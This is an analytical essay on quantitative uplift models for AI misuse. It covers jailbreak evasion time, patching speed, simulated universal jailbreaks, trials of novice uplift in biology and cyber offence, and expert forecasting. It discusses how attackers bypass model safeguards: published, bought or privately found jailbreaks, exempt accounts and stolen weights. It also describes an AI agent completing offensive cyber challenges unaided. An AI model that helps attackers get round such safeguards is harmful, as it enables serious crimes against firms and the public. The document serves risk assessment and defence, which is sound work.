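The speed of patching can matter more than the difficulty of finding a jailbreak. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, though its search times rose roughly 40-fold, to several hours, according to the UK government. An attacker who spends several hours searching once, at the start of a 90-day attempt, loses almost no time. If patches force a new search every day, the attacker loses a large part of each working day. A novice would probably need longer than AISI's experts, but could also copy a bypass that an expert has published.

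Anthropic reports that it knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak against its ASL-3 filters in more than six months. However, it took longer than it had hoped to fix the ones it learned about privately through its bug bounty programme and outside red teams.

E(r) also differs from person to person, which an average doesn't show. If everyone in the example needs half a day per request, a 90-day attempt succeeds 1 per cent of the time. Suppose instead that half the actors know a working bypass and lose no time, while the other half need a whole day per request. The average is still half a day, but the first group succeeds 3 per cent of the time and the second, with 30 useful days, 0.5 per cent. The overall success rate is then 1.75 per cent. Clymer and colleagues define E(r) as a random variable, which allows for such differences, but a developer who enters only the average leaves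 them out.

The times could vary widely between the routes in Anthropic's list of threats. An attacker might use a published jailbreak, find one alone, buy one, misuse an account that Anthropic has exempted from its filters, or steal the model's weights. Exempt accounts have no filters to evade. One life sciences company can use up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users had exemptions outside the government product. Anthropic considers misuse of this access unlikely but not implausible. A developer could run the uplift model separately for each route and weight the results by how many attackers are likely to take it.

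Someone who buys a jailbreak spends money instead of time, and the formula has no term for money. Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, which is more than the novice's whole budget in Clymer and colleagues' paper. But the person who found the jailbreak could earn more by selling it to ten such novices for $5,000 each. Anthropic watches for black markets partly because they would show whether its payments are too low.

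The equation makes the simplifying assumption that answers obtained by evasion are as good as those from the pre-mitigation assistant, which makes the estimate more cautious. In Anthropic's limited testing, most jailbreaks seemed to make answers worse, sometimes substantially, so an attacker would learn less from the same number of answers.

### What the pathway decides

Every input describes a particular pathway, and none carries over safely to another. A rough comparison of two pathways shows how much they can differ:

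| Input | Extortion of a small firm | Biological attack by a novice |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year (a) | Many, since criminals can try one firm after another | Few |
| Damage per success (D) | A ransom and lost business | Possibly mass deaths |
| Time invested (T) | Days or weeks | Months |
| Success with no assistant | Well above zero for practised criminals | Very low |
| Success with the pre-mitigation assistant | Depends on which steps the criminal finds hard | Also depends on laboratory access and practical skill |
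| Requests (Q) | Perhaps a few, if the criminal buys the malware | Dozens or more, over weeks or months |
| Evasion time, E(r) | Short where requests resemble ordinary security work | Longer where filters block the whole topic |

The word "attempt" needs a definition for each pathway. An extortionist might spend 30 days preparing and then one day on each of 20 firms. A modeller can call this one attempt of 50 days, with the damage from all the firms counted together, or 20 attempts of one day each that share the same preparation. Treating it as 20 attempts of 50 days would count the preparation 20 times and exaggerate how much the safeguards delay each attack. In their scenario about brokers who sell access to networks, the SaferAI team handled this problem by treating the preparation as always successful and calculating the chance of success only for the attack on each target.

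The number of answers an attacker needs has the largest effect on what safeguards can achieve. If each answer takes half a day, three answers take a day and a half and 300 take 150 days. On the three-answer pathway, an attacker with 90 days still has 88.5 left, so the chance of success hardly falls. To delay this attacker by 150 days, the safeguards would have to make each answer take 50 days. Clymer and colleagues' argument is therefore hard to make when a few requests are enough.

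Anthropic's argument for its biological safeguards makes the opposite assumption, that a non-expert would need dozens of queries over weeks, if not months. When Anthropic introduced the ASL-3 protections with Claude Opus 4, it aimed them at long chains of answers that would support a whole project and did not try to defend against jailbreaks that work only in some cases. In the later Risk Report, Anthropic acknowledges that a non-expert might get a detailed plan in a single session and carry it out without further help. It thinks sustained help is much more likely to matter, but says it can't be confident of this and would have less confidence in its safeguards if short conversations were enough.

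Anthropic's earlier forecast was that highly effective public jailbreaks would be available on one day in every five to ten, or less often. Someone who needs help throughout a 90-day project would then have a jailbreak on only 9 to 18 of those days, but someone who needs a single session can wait until one is available. If a jailbreak is available on one day in ten and the days are independent, the chance of at least one such day in a month is about 96 per cent (1 − 0.9³⁰). In practice, jailbreaks probably last several days and are followed by longer gaps, which makes the wait less predictable, but safeguards that work nine days out of ten are still weak protection on this pathway.

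For pathways like these, a developer may have to reduce risk by other means. Clymer and colleagues point out that the model can also include measures outside the AI system, because they lower the damage per success or the chance of success with or without the assistant. The AI Security Institute gives hardening critical infrastructure as an example. Such measures help just as much when the attacker needs only three answers. If better backups halved the damage per success in the worked example, the uplift would fall from $20.5 million to about $10 million with no change to the safeguards.

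### Testing the assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model:

1. Nobody causes large-scale harm through the pathway in less than two weeks.
2. The number of attempts a year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over the year.
3. The attempts are independent of one another.
4. The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes.
5. People facing safeguards make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without them.
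6. People make a fixed number of requests a day and gain nothing from making more.

They accept that some of these are false but argue that a developer can make them all conservative by choosing inputs that overstate the risk. For several of them, this is harder than it sounds.

The fixed number of attempts is the most doubtful. An assistant that makes a crime easier may attract people who would never have tried it, and let others try more often. Suppose that attempts in the worked example double to 200 once the assistant is available. The safeguarded assistant then allows 1.44 successes a year, against 0.31 in a world without it, and the uplift is $56.5 million instead of $20.5 million. A cautious developer might think it enough to enter 200 as the value of a. But the formula would then also double the baseline, to 0.62, and give an uplift of only $41 million. The extra attempts exist because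 of the assistant, so the developer needs two values of a:

U = D × (a_post × average p_post − a_none × average p_none)

The assumption about time is broader than it looks, because the success curves can capture any way the assistant raises the chance of success for a given amount of time, including by supplying skills the person lacks. They don't account for changes in the damage per success. For example, an assistant that finds the most sensitive of a firm's stolen files may increase the ransom. If it raised the damage per success in the example from $50 million to $60 million, the uplift would be $27.7 million (0.72 × $60 million − 0.31 × $50 million).

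The assistant could also change how long people persist, since someone who makes quick progress in the first month has more reason to continue. If ten of the people who would have stopped after 30 days continued for 90, expected successes with the safeguarded assistant would rise from 0.72 to 0.80, and the uplift would rise to $24.5 million.

The SaferAI team allow for several of these effects by estimating four factors separately: the number of actors, the attempts per actor, the chance of success and the damage. No single factor was the main source of uplift in all nine scenarios. They also calculate "volume uplift", the number of attacks a year with AI divided by the number without it. It was largest for amateur phishing and for data theft with bought passwords, so assuming a fixed number of attempts may be least suitable for low-skilled cybercrime. The team describe their results as illustrative.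 Their model assumes that attackers have complete access to the AI's dangerous capabilities, so it can't measure the effect of safeguards. A developer could combine the two approaches by estimating all four factors and using Clymer and colleagues' evasion time to work out the chance of success.

Leaving out deterrence makes the estimate too high, because some people stop at the first refusal even when it would be easy to get round. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models open-weight releases, includes this effect by assuming that safeguards deter a fixed share of opportunistic misuse, even though skilled users can remove them. It weighs this benefit against the friction that safeguards cause for defenders. If safeguards in the worked example deterred 30 per cent of actors from the crime altogether, the uplift would fall to $9.7 million. If those people carried on without the assistant,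 the uplift would fall to about $14 million. Clymer and colleagues' uplift model also leaves out the friction for defenders, so a developer can't use it alone to decide how strict the safeguards should be.

Independence matters more for how bad a single year could be than for the expected harm, because the average number of successes is the same whether or not they come together. If successes occur independently at an average of 0.72 a year, the chance of at least one in a given year is roughly even. If a shared jailbreak makes them come four at a time, a year with any success is much less likely, but four at once could overwhelm responders.

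Clymer and colleagues advise setting the fixed daily number of requests, Q, at an upper bound for the whole pathway, to keep the safety case conservative. This is right for their test of patching, in which the red team can use a bypass for that many requests before the developer closes it. In the equation for evasion time, however, a high Q makes the case less conservative. If p_pre stays the same, a higher Q means that the attacker needs more answers to make the same progress, and so spends more time getting past the safeguards. With four requests a day instead of two, a 90-day attempt in the example would contain 30 useful days instead of 45, and its estimated chance of success would fall from 1 to 0.5 per cent. If the real attacker needs only two answers a day, the higher number makes the estimate half what it should be. The developer can avoid this by using a high number for the patching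 test and a low one for the equation.

### When the safeguards suddenly fail

The uplift changes whenever someone finds a faster way past the safeguards, so Clymer and colleagues recommend that the red team keep working after release, perhaps through a bug bounty programme. The developer updates E(r) with each new result and recalculates the risk. This gives early warning of weaker safeguards but not of changes in the other inputs, such as a doubling in the number of criminals trying the pathway.

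How quickly a developer has to react is the question behind Clymer and colleagues' simulation of a universal jailbreak that defeats every safeguard at once. It works like this:

1. Draw random start dates for the attempts.
2. Let each attempt's chance of success grow along the safeguarded curve until the jailbreak appears.
3. On that day, find the point on the pre-mitigation curve with the same chance of success.
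4. Continue each attempt from that point along the pre-mitigation curve.
5. Add up the chances of success for attempts that end on each day, and convert the result into damage per year.

They run this many times, average the results, and find that risk takes three months to pass the threshold with their example settings.

The worked example shows where the delay comes from. Suppose the safeguards fail on day 60 of a 90-day attempt. The attacker has had 30 useful days and now gets 30 more without interruption, which makes 60. Reading between the known points of the curve, the chance of success is about 1.7 per cent, compared with 1 per cent if the safeguards had held and 3 per cent if they had never existed. Only people who start after the failure get the full benefit, and they need another 90 days to finish. The same calculation for all three lengths of attempt gives these figures, with months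 of 30 days:

| Time since the safeguards failed | Uplift, in dollars a year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20.5 million |
| 1 month | 43.7 million |
| 2 months | 57.8 million |
| 3 months | 72.0 million |
| 6 months | 84.5 million |

The time a developer has to respond depends on its risk threshold as well as the pathway. Risk passes a $60 million threshold shortly after two months, but it passes a $30 million threshold in under two weeks, so a developer that takes a month to respond is too late. A company that releases a model with risk just below its threshold therefore needs to respond faster than one whose model is well below it.

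Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer promises to correct a dangerous deployment within one month of identifying the risk. The three months in their simulation begin when the jailbreak appears, so the developer has about two months to notice it. With the $60 million threshold in the worked example, that falls to about one month. A jailbreak that circulates privately may stay hidden for longer than that. Anthropic's investigators found none on sale, but the company admits it is hard to tell whether none existed or the investigators couldn't get into the places where people sell them.

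People keep the answers they got before the safeguards were repaired. If the developer in the example repaired the safeguards after a month, risk would peak at $43.7 million. A month later it would still be about $35 million, because many of the attempts under way would have benefited from the 30 days of unrestricted help.

The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how often people make attempts, though a widely publicised jailbreak could well attract more of them. The simulation keeps the earlier assumption that extra requests in a day are useless. If an attacker could collect and save every answer on the first day, fixing the jailbreak a month later would not affect that attempt.

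A developer can quickly cut off access to a model that runs on its own servers, as a recent case shows. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order that arrived on the afternoon of 12 June, after researchers had found a way round the model's cyber safeguards. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back* reports that Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it couldn't check nationality in real time. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. By then, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocked more harmless programming work.

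This response was well within the one-month limit, but it might not have been necessary under an uplift model. Less capable models could find the same flaws, so the bypass added little or nothing to what attackers could already do. Unlike the simulated jailbreak, the bypass also did not work for the whole range of harmful requests.

Anthropic has since developed a scale for rating the severity of cyber jailbreaks. SecurityBrief UK reports that the scale adds four scores, and that staff can raise the rating if the total seems to understate the danger, such as when the flaws are in widely used software. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks gets the highest rating. Such a scale helps a company decide within hours which reports to deal with first. It doesn't give expected damage per year, so the developer still needs an uplift model to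 check whether a jailbreak has pushed a pathway over its risk threshold.

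## Putting numbers into an uplift model

The figures in the last section's worked example were invented. To make a real estimate, a developer has to find out how many people attempt the crime, how often they succeed without AI, and how much a particular model would change both. Incident records cover part of the baseline, but they can't cover attacks that use an unreleased model.

Developers can fill this gap with expert judgement, benchmark scores or human trials. Experts can estimate any input, including the number of criminals and the damage, but their estimates are hard to check. Benchmarks cost little to run and are repeatable, but someone still has to judge what solving a puzzle implies for a real attack. Human trials measure what people achieve with a model, but only on safe tasks and with models that already exist, and they usually measure only the chance of success.

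### SaferAI's method

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* combines expert judgement with benchmark scores, and applies the combination to the nine scenarios listed earlier. The SaferAI team calculate the yearly risk in each scenario as

R = N × F × P × D

where N is the number of actors, F the attempts each actor makes per year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D the damage per success. Suppose, with invented figures, that 500 criminals each attack 40 small firms a year, 2 per cent of attacks succeed, and each success costs $200,000. The expected damage is $80 million a year. If AI raises these inputs to 600 criminals, 50 attacks, 3 per cent and $220,000, the damage rises to $198 million. No input has risen by more than half, but the total is about 2.5 times as large.

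The team's procedure for each scenario runs as follows:

1. Divide the attack into ATT&CK tactics, and leave out any tactic whose failure would not stop the attack.
2. Estimate all four factors for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI.
3. Choose a benchmark for each factor.
4. Ask experts what the factor would be if attackers had a model that could solve a given benchmark task.
5. Turn each expert's answers into probability distributions.
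6. Draw values from these distributions many times, multiply them, and record the range of results.

An attack succeeds only if every tactic succeeds, so the tactics' chances of success are multiplied together. Where the team split a tactic into techniques, they combined the techniques in one of three ways. Under AND, the attacker needs every technique. Under OR, one is enough and the attacker can try them all. Under CHOICE, one is enough but the attacker can try only one. If two techniques work 30 and 20 per cent of the time, AND gives 6 per cent (0.3 × 0.2) and OR gives 44 per cent (0.3 + 0.2 − 0.06). CHOICE gives between 20 and 30 per cent, depending on which technique attackers pick. The OR formula assumes that the techniques fail independently. If a well-maintained network defeats both for the same reason, the true figure is below 44 per cent.

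For the baseline, the team used reports from government agencies, police, security companies and the specialist press. One expert reviewed each finished baseline, and the team usually accepted the expert's suggested changes. The team acknowledges that reviewers who see a finished estimate may stay too close to it. Much of the data comes from the two or three years before the study. GPT-4o already solved 12.5 per cent of one of the team's benchmarks in May 2024, so the data doesn't quite fit a baseline that assumes no useful AI.

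That benchmark is Cybench, which has 40 capture-the-flag tasks. The team ranked them by the fastest human team's solve time. Their other benchmark, BountyBench, has 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report flaws. Language models ranked these by difficulty, and a security expert checked part of the ranking. The experts then considered five tasks from each benchmark and assumed, for each one, that the model could solve that task and all the easier ones. Real models don't solve tasks strictly in order of difficulty, so the team had to approximate where an actual model falls on the scale.

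Neither benchmark tests social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access or information. Benchmark scores are also only loosely linked to the number of attackers. Whether a petty criminal takes up extortion depends on the tools available, the chance of arrest and the likely income, and a model's score on a security puzzle is weak evidence about arrest or income.

The experts gave a best guess, a range, and their confidence that the true value lay within the range. Between the two rounds of estimates, they discussed their answers in a workshop led by superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts. To save time, the team skipped any step with a baseline chance of success of at least 85 per cent. This loses little, because making such a step certain raises the overall chance of success by at most 18 per cent (1 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 1.18).

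The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates the range of possible totals by repeated random draws. In each draw, the computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values. They all come from one expert because someone who expects many attackers may also expect high damage. Mixing values from different experts would hide this pattern and make extreme totals look rarer than the experts believe they are.

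### Multiplying the steps

Each chance in the product assumes that all the earlier steps worked, so by the later steps an expert would have to keep a long list of conditions in mind. The SaferAI team therefore asked for the chance of each step given only the step before it, at a given benchmark level B:

P(sᵢ | sᵢ₋₁, B)

They justify this by noting that the whole attack fails if any step fails, which is true but doesn't make the two chances equal. The shortcut is exact if "the previous step succeeded" means that the attacker has completed every step up to that point. If it means only that the attacker completed that one step, the shortcut can give the wrong answer, because success at the earlier steps is also evidence about the attacker.

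Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each step 90 per cent of the time, while the other half succeed 10 per cent of the time. An attacker who has completed one step is probably skilled, and has an 82 per cent chance at the next. One who has completed nine is almost certainly skilled, and has a 90 per cent chance at the tenth. The true chance of completing all ten steps is about 17 per cent (half of 0.9¹⁰). An expert who estimated the chance of each step given only success at the previous one would get about 8 per cent (0.5 × 0.82⁹).

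Setting the benchmark level accounts for steps that succeed or fail together because of the model's ability, but not for steps linked by the attacker's skill or the victim's weak defences. A modeller can account for those links by asking experts, "Given that the attack has succeeded up to this point, what is the chance that the next step works?" Experts can answer this as easily as a question that leaves out the condition.

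### Human and simulated experts

The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine gave estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. For all nine scenarios, the team also used five simulated experts, copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 instructed to answer as different kinds of security specialist. A human expert then checked the simulated estimates for implausible values.

The ransomware scenario allows a direct comparison between simulated and human experts. The simulated experts' estimates of the chance of success at each step were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, and never more than 15 per cent away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70 per cent lower. These differences compound when the factors are multiplied. If the simulated experts' estimates of actors, attempts and damage were each 55 per cent below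 the human figures, their total would be about a tenth of the human total (0.45³ ≈ 0.09). The human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could indeed be more than ten times the simulated one.

This doesn't show that the human experts were right. Their average lay above the middle half of their results, so a small share of very high values pulled it up. If eight experts thought AI would double the risk and one thought AI would multiply it by 50, the average would be about 7, although none of them believes that figure.

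The human experts also varied in how well they judged their own uncertainty. An expert whose estimates are far from the group's has reason to give wide ranges, but the correlation between that distance and the width of the ranges varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts. One expert gave an estimate for attackers with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing. Another gave the same answer for every benchmark task, regardless of difficulty.

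The simulated experts made a different mistake by sometimes predicting less uplift from a model that could solve a harder task than from one that could solve only an easier one. They had been told in the instructions that the stronger model could do both. They also agreed with each other more than the humans did. Five copies of one model probably make the same errors, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

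With the best AI of October 2025, the results showed more risk than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in amateur phishing. The results for eight of the nine scenarios rest on simulated experts alone. The number of attempts per actor was never the main cause of the change. The team measured each factor's contribution by splitting the total increase in proportion to the logarithm of each factor's growth. In the invented example above, the higher chance of success would account for about 45 per cent of the increase and the higher damage for about 11 per cent.

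Risk fell below the baseline in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large firms, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower and less lopsided ranges than the baseline's. For quantities, the team used a distribution whose average is

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose the baseline ransom is most likely $500,000 but could be anywhere from $100,000 to $10 million, which gives an average of about $2 million. A simulated expert then raises the most likely ransom to $600,000 but gives a narrower range of $300,000 to $1.5 million. The average falls by almost two thirds, to $700,000, even though the expert expected AI to increase the typical ransom. Small falls also compound. In the espionage scenario all four factors fell, and four falls of 10 per cent would reduce the total by about a third.

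The same narrowing affected some factors in other scenarios, including data theft and denial of service, but other increases outweighed it. The estimates for those scenarios may therefore also be too low. A modeller could correct for the narrowing by asking the simulated experts to estimate the baseline too, so that both averages come from ranges of similar width.

The team advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, and suggest using them only for comparisons, such as which risks to address first. Their setting for current AI is also out of date, as it assumed a model that could solve 55 per cent of Cybench and 12.5 per cent of BountyBench. Models have since improved so much at capture-the-flag tasks that the team's other setting, in which AI solves everything in both benchmarks, is probably the better guide for Cybench. It is less clear how close current models are to solving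 all of BountyBench, which uses flaws in real software. Once models solve both benchmarks completely, the team would need harder ones and another round of expert estimates.

### Trials with novices in biology

Researchers can check some of these judgements by measuring what people do. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks, three of which were the core steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a safe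 stand-in, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent, but the tasks were much harder than they expected.

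The trial showed signs of a modest benefit. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, and those who succeeded at growing cells did so about six days sooner. They also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 per cent range of 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a slight hindrance and a large benefit, but excludes the fivefold gain that Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of a safety concern.

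Where a study estimates uplift for a whole sequence of steps, that estimate is a better input to an uplift model than a per-task figure applied at each step. The study's estimate for the whole core sequence is 1.3, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35, whereas applying the 1.4 at each of three steps would multiply the overall chance by 2.7. Gains on separate tasks may not carry through to the end, particularly if the people who gain at an early step would have failed later anyway.

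The trial also covers only part of a biological pathway. It supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and it simplified some of the work. But participants could use the models only during the sessions, and 40 per cent of those with AI never uploaded a picture to it. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, helped to fund the trial, though Hong and colleagues say funders had no authority over its design.

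Results from computer-based biology tests are very different from those of the laboratory trial. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI outperformed novices with only the internet, and even experts, on computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the written part of the work no longer held novices back. In the laboratory, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos show people what to do with their hands. A developer who applied the uplift from a written test to a whole biological pathway would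 badly overestimate the total uplift if laboratory work is the bottleneck.

The laboratory trial is also a rare chance to check experts' forecasts. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict its results:

| Group | Median forecast without AI | Median forecast with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (30) | 8% | 16% |
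| Virologists (17) | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters (77) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Although the virologists know the work best, their forecasts were the furthest from the actual success rates. But their medians imply that AI would multiply success by only 1.3, while the superforecasters' imply a doubling. An uplift model needs both the success rate and how much AI changes it, and the group that is better at forecasting one may be worse at the other. This is a good reason to include both specialists and forecasters, but small groups and a single trial are too little evidence to prefer forecasters.

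### Trials in cyber offence

The closest equivalent in cyber offence is a trial that the research organisation RAND ran for the AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 157 people tried to carry out three simulated attacks from start to finish, half of them with 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Almost nobody completed the two harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest one, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI for novices and 5 points higher for people with technical skills, but the estimates were generally not statistically significant.

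Novices gained most on the first questions of an attack, which suggests that AI helped them more with getting started than with later stages. In an uplift model, this could affect the number of actors as well as the chance of success, because some people who now give up at the beginning would make a real attempt. A trial with a fixed number of paid participants can't measure how many more people would try.

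Half of the participants with AI had requests refused, and 40 per cent of those participants needed at least three further attempts to get an answer. The trial therefore measured models with some of their safeguards in place. A developer who used its results for the pre-mitigation model and then subtracted the effect of safeguards would count part of that effect twice. The biology trial ran without classifiers, so its results are closer to what a pre-mitigation model would produce.

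By the time RAND published these results in May 2026, they no longer described what a novice could do. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, which lets a model run commands by itself, using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers put no real security knowledge in their instructions and intervened only when a process got stuck.

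Both the models and the way people used them had changed. The trial's participants had to carry out a chatbot's advice themselves, while Claude Code did the work. The comparison can't separate these two effects, but a modeller doesn't need it to, since an attacker today has both the newer models and agents that can do the work. The comparison also supports Vaccaro and colleagues' recommendation to test the AI alone as well as people with AI. When the AI can finish the task unaided, a novice's skill at the task hardly matters, and the chance of success depends on whether the novice can install the program and get past its safeguards.

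Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that unskilled people can exploit many unpatched systems, or soon will be able to. They don't conclude that novices can now break into any network, because the challenges had no defenders and AI may help defenders too. For the small-firm extortion, their assumption supports a high chance that attackers get into a neglected network and spread through it, but it isn't evidence about whether they could collect the ransom.

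Evidence on who gains most from AI is mixed. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on a three-day competition in which the training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that didn't. Experienced teams gained a lot from AI and less skilled teams gained much less, the reverse of the pattern in the RAND trial. But the teams weren't assigned at random, so those that used AI may have differed in other ways. A developer building a model for novices should give the RAND trial more weight, but still use a wide range.

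### The dispute over quantification

Goemans and colleagues think a numerical safety case needs more rigour than is currently achievable. The SaferAI team and Clymer and colleagues reply that explicit numbers expose disagreement. If one expert calls a risk "low" and another calls it "significant", they may agree, or their estimates may differ by a factor of a hundred. If both give values for N, F, P and D, anyone can see where they differ.

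SaferAI's results partly support this reply. The human experts broadly agreed on the chances of success but differed far more on quantities such as the number of attackers. Data from police and insurers would therefore improve the estimate more than another capture-the-flag test would. But SaferAI also found that no single factor accounts for most of the uncertainty in the total, so better data on attackers alone would still leave a wide range.

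The doubters have plenty of evidence too. Before they knew the results of the biology trial, the forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey gave a median estimate of 0.3 per cent for the chance of a very large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, but the middle half of their answers ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range. A safety case that needed the risk to be below 0.1 per cent would pass or fail depending on whom the developer asked. After the forecasters saw the results and each other's answers, the range narrowed considerably and the median fell to 0.2 per cent. The evidence may have brought them closer to the truth, or they may have moved towards each other.

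The survey also shows why a trial result shouldn't be used as a risk estimate. The forecasters thought that if a later trial found a fivefold gain in laboratory success, the risk of an outbreak would only roughly double, from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. That is plausible because their definition includes laboratory accidents, which have little to do with novices, and because an attacker needs more than laboratory skill. A developer who multiplied the whole risk by five would assume that novices cause all of it.

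Some pathways can't be quantified. If amateurs never attack industrial plants today, the baseline is zero, and no ratio can express how much AI adds. The SaferAI team accept that their method has trouble with such cases and doesn't work for attacks that nobody has thought of. They also ask experts for average damage, which is hard to judge when a few rare disasters account for most of the harm. If an attack usually causes $1 million in damage but causes $10 billion once in 1,000 times, the average is about $11 million, and an expert who thinks only of typical cases would miss more than nine tenths of it. It would help to ask separately for the chance that damage exceeds some very large sum.

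The two sides disagree less than it seems, because they want numbers for different purposes. Goemans and colleagues want to show that a system is safe, which means showing that its risk is below a threshold. An estimate of $1 million to $100 million can't show that the risk is below $20 million. The SaferAI team mostly want to compare risks and find out what to study next, and a wide range may be good enough for that. The quantitative thresholds that Jackson and colleagues want could work despite the uncertainty if a company compared them with the upper end of the range instead of the average, but it would then have to restrict some models that are safe.

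### Conclusions that survive wide uncertainty

A bottleneck often stays the same whatever values a modeller picks. Suppose experts give these ranges for an inexperienced criminal without AI:

| Step | Chance of success | Gain if a model made the step certain |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the malware | 5–20% | 5 to 20 times |
| Getting into the network | 60–80% | 1.3 to 1.7 times |
| Spreading inside it | 70–90% | 1.1 to 1.4 times |
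| Collecting the ransom | 80–95% | 1.1 to 1.3 times |

The overall chance of success could be anywhere from 1.7 to 13.7 per cent, an eightfold range, but help with the malware matters most throughout that range. A developer could therefore decide to concentrate safeguards on that step without knowing how many criminals there are or how much damage each success causes. The conclusion would fail only if the steps were ranked wrongly, for example because someone overlooked that the criminal can buy malware.

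Rankings of pathways can be robust too, provided that the modeller accounts for uncertainties the estimates share. Suppose one pathway adds between $10 million and $100 million of harm a year and another adds between $5 million and $50 million. If the ranges are wide because nobody knows how quickly criminals will adopt AI, and the same speed applies to both, the first pathway is always twice as harmful. If the uncertainties are unrelated and each estimate is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the first is worse only about three quarters of the time. A Monte Carlo simulation can calculate how often the first pathway is worse, as long as each draw uses the same adoption speed for both.

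SaferAI's own rankings need more careful interpretation, because the simulated experts' errors differ between scenarios. In the paired ransomware scenarios, the number of criminals attacking small firms grew with AI, while the number attacking large firms barely changed. AI may not help criminals move up to larger victims, but the difference could also partly reflect the method, because narrow ranges lowered the estimates in two scenarios, including large-firm ransomware. The ranking of attack steps also varies between scenarios. Getting initial access was among the steps where AI helped most in many scenarios, but in some its estimated chance of success fell.

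A developer can make a release decision despite uncertainty if its threshold lies outside the estimated range of harm. With the earlier range of $100,000 to $20 million of added harm a year, a developer with a $100 million threshold can proceed without narrowing the range, and one with a $50,000 threshold has to strengthen its safeguards. A developer with a $5 million threshold needs to find out which input determines whether the estimate reaches the threshold. If there are 100 to 1,000 attempts a year, the success rate rises by 10 percentage points, and each success causes $50,000 of damage, the added harm is $500,000 to $5 million a year. It reaches the threshold only if the number of attempts is near the top of its range, so a better estimate of that number would help the developer more than another capability test.
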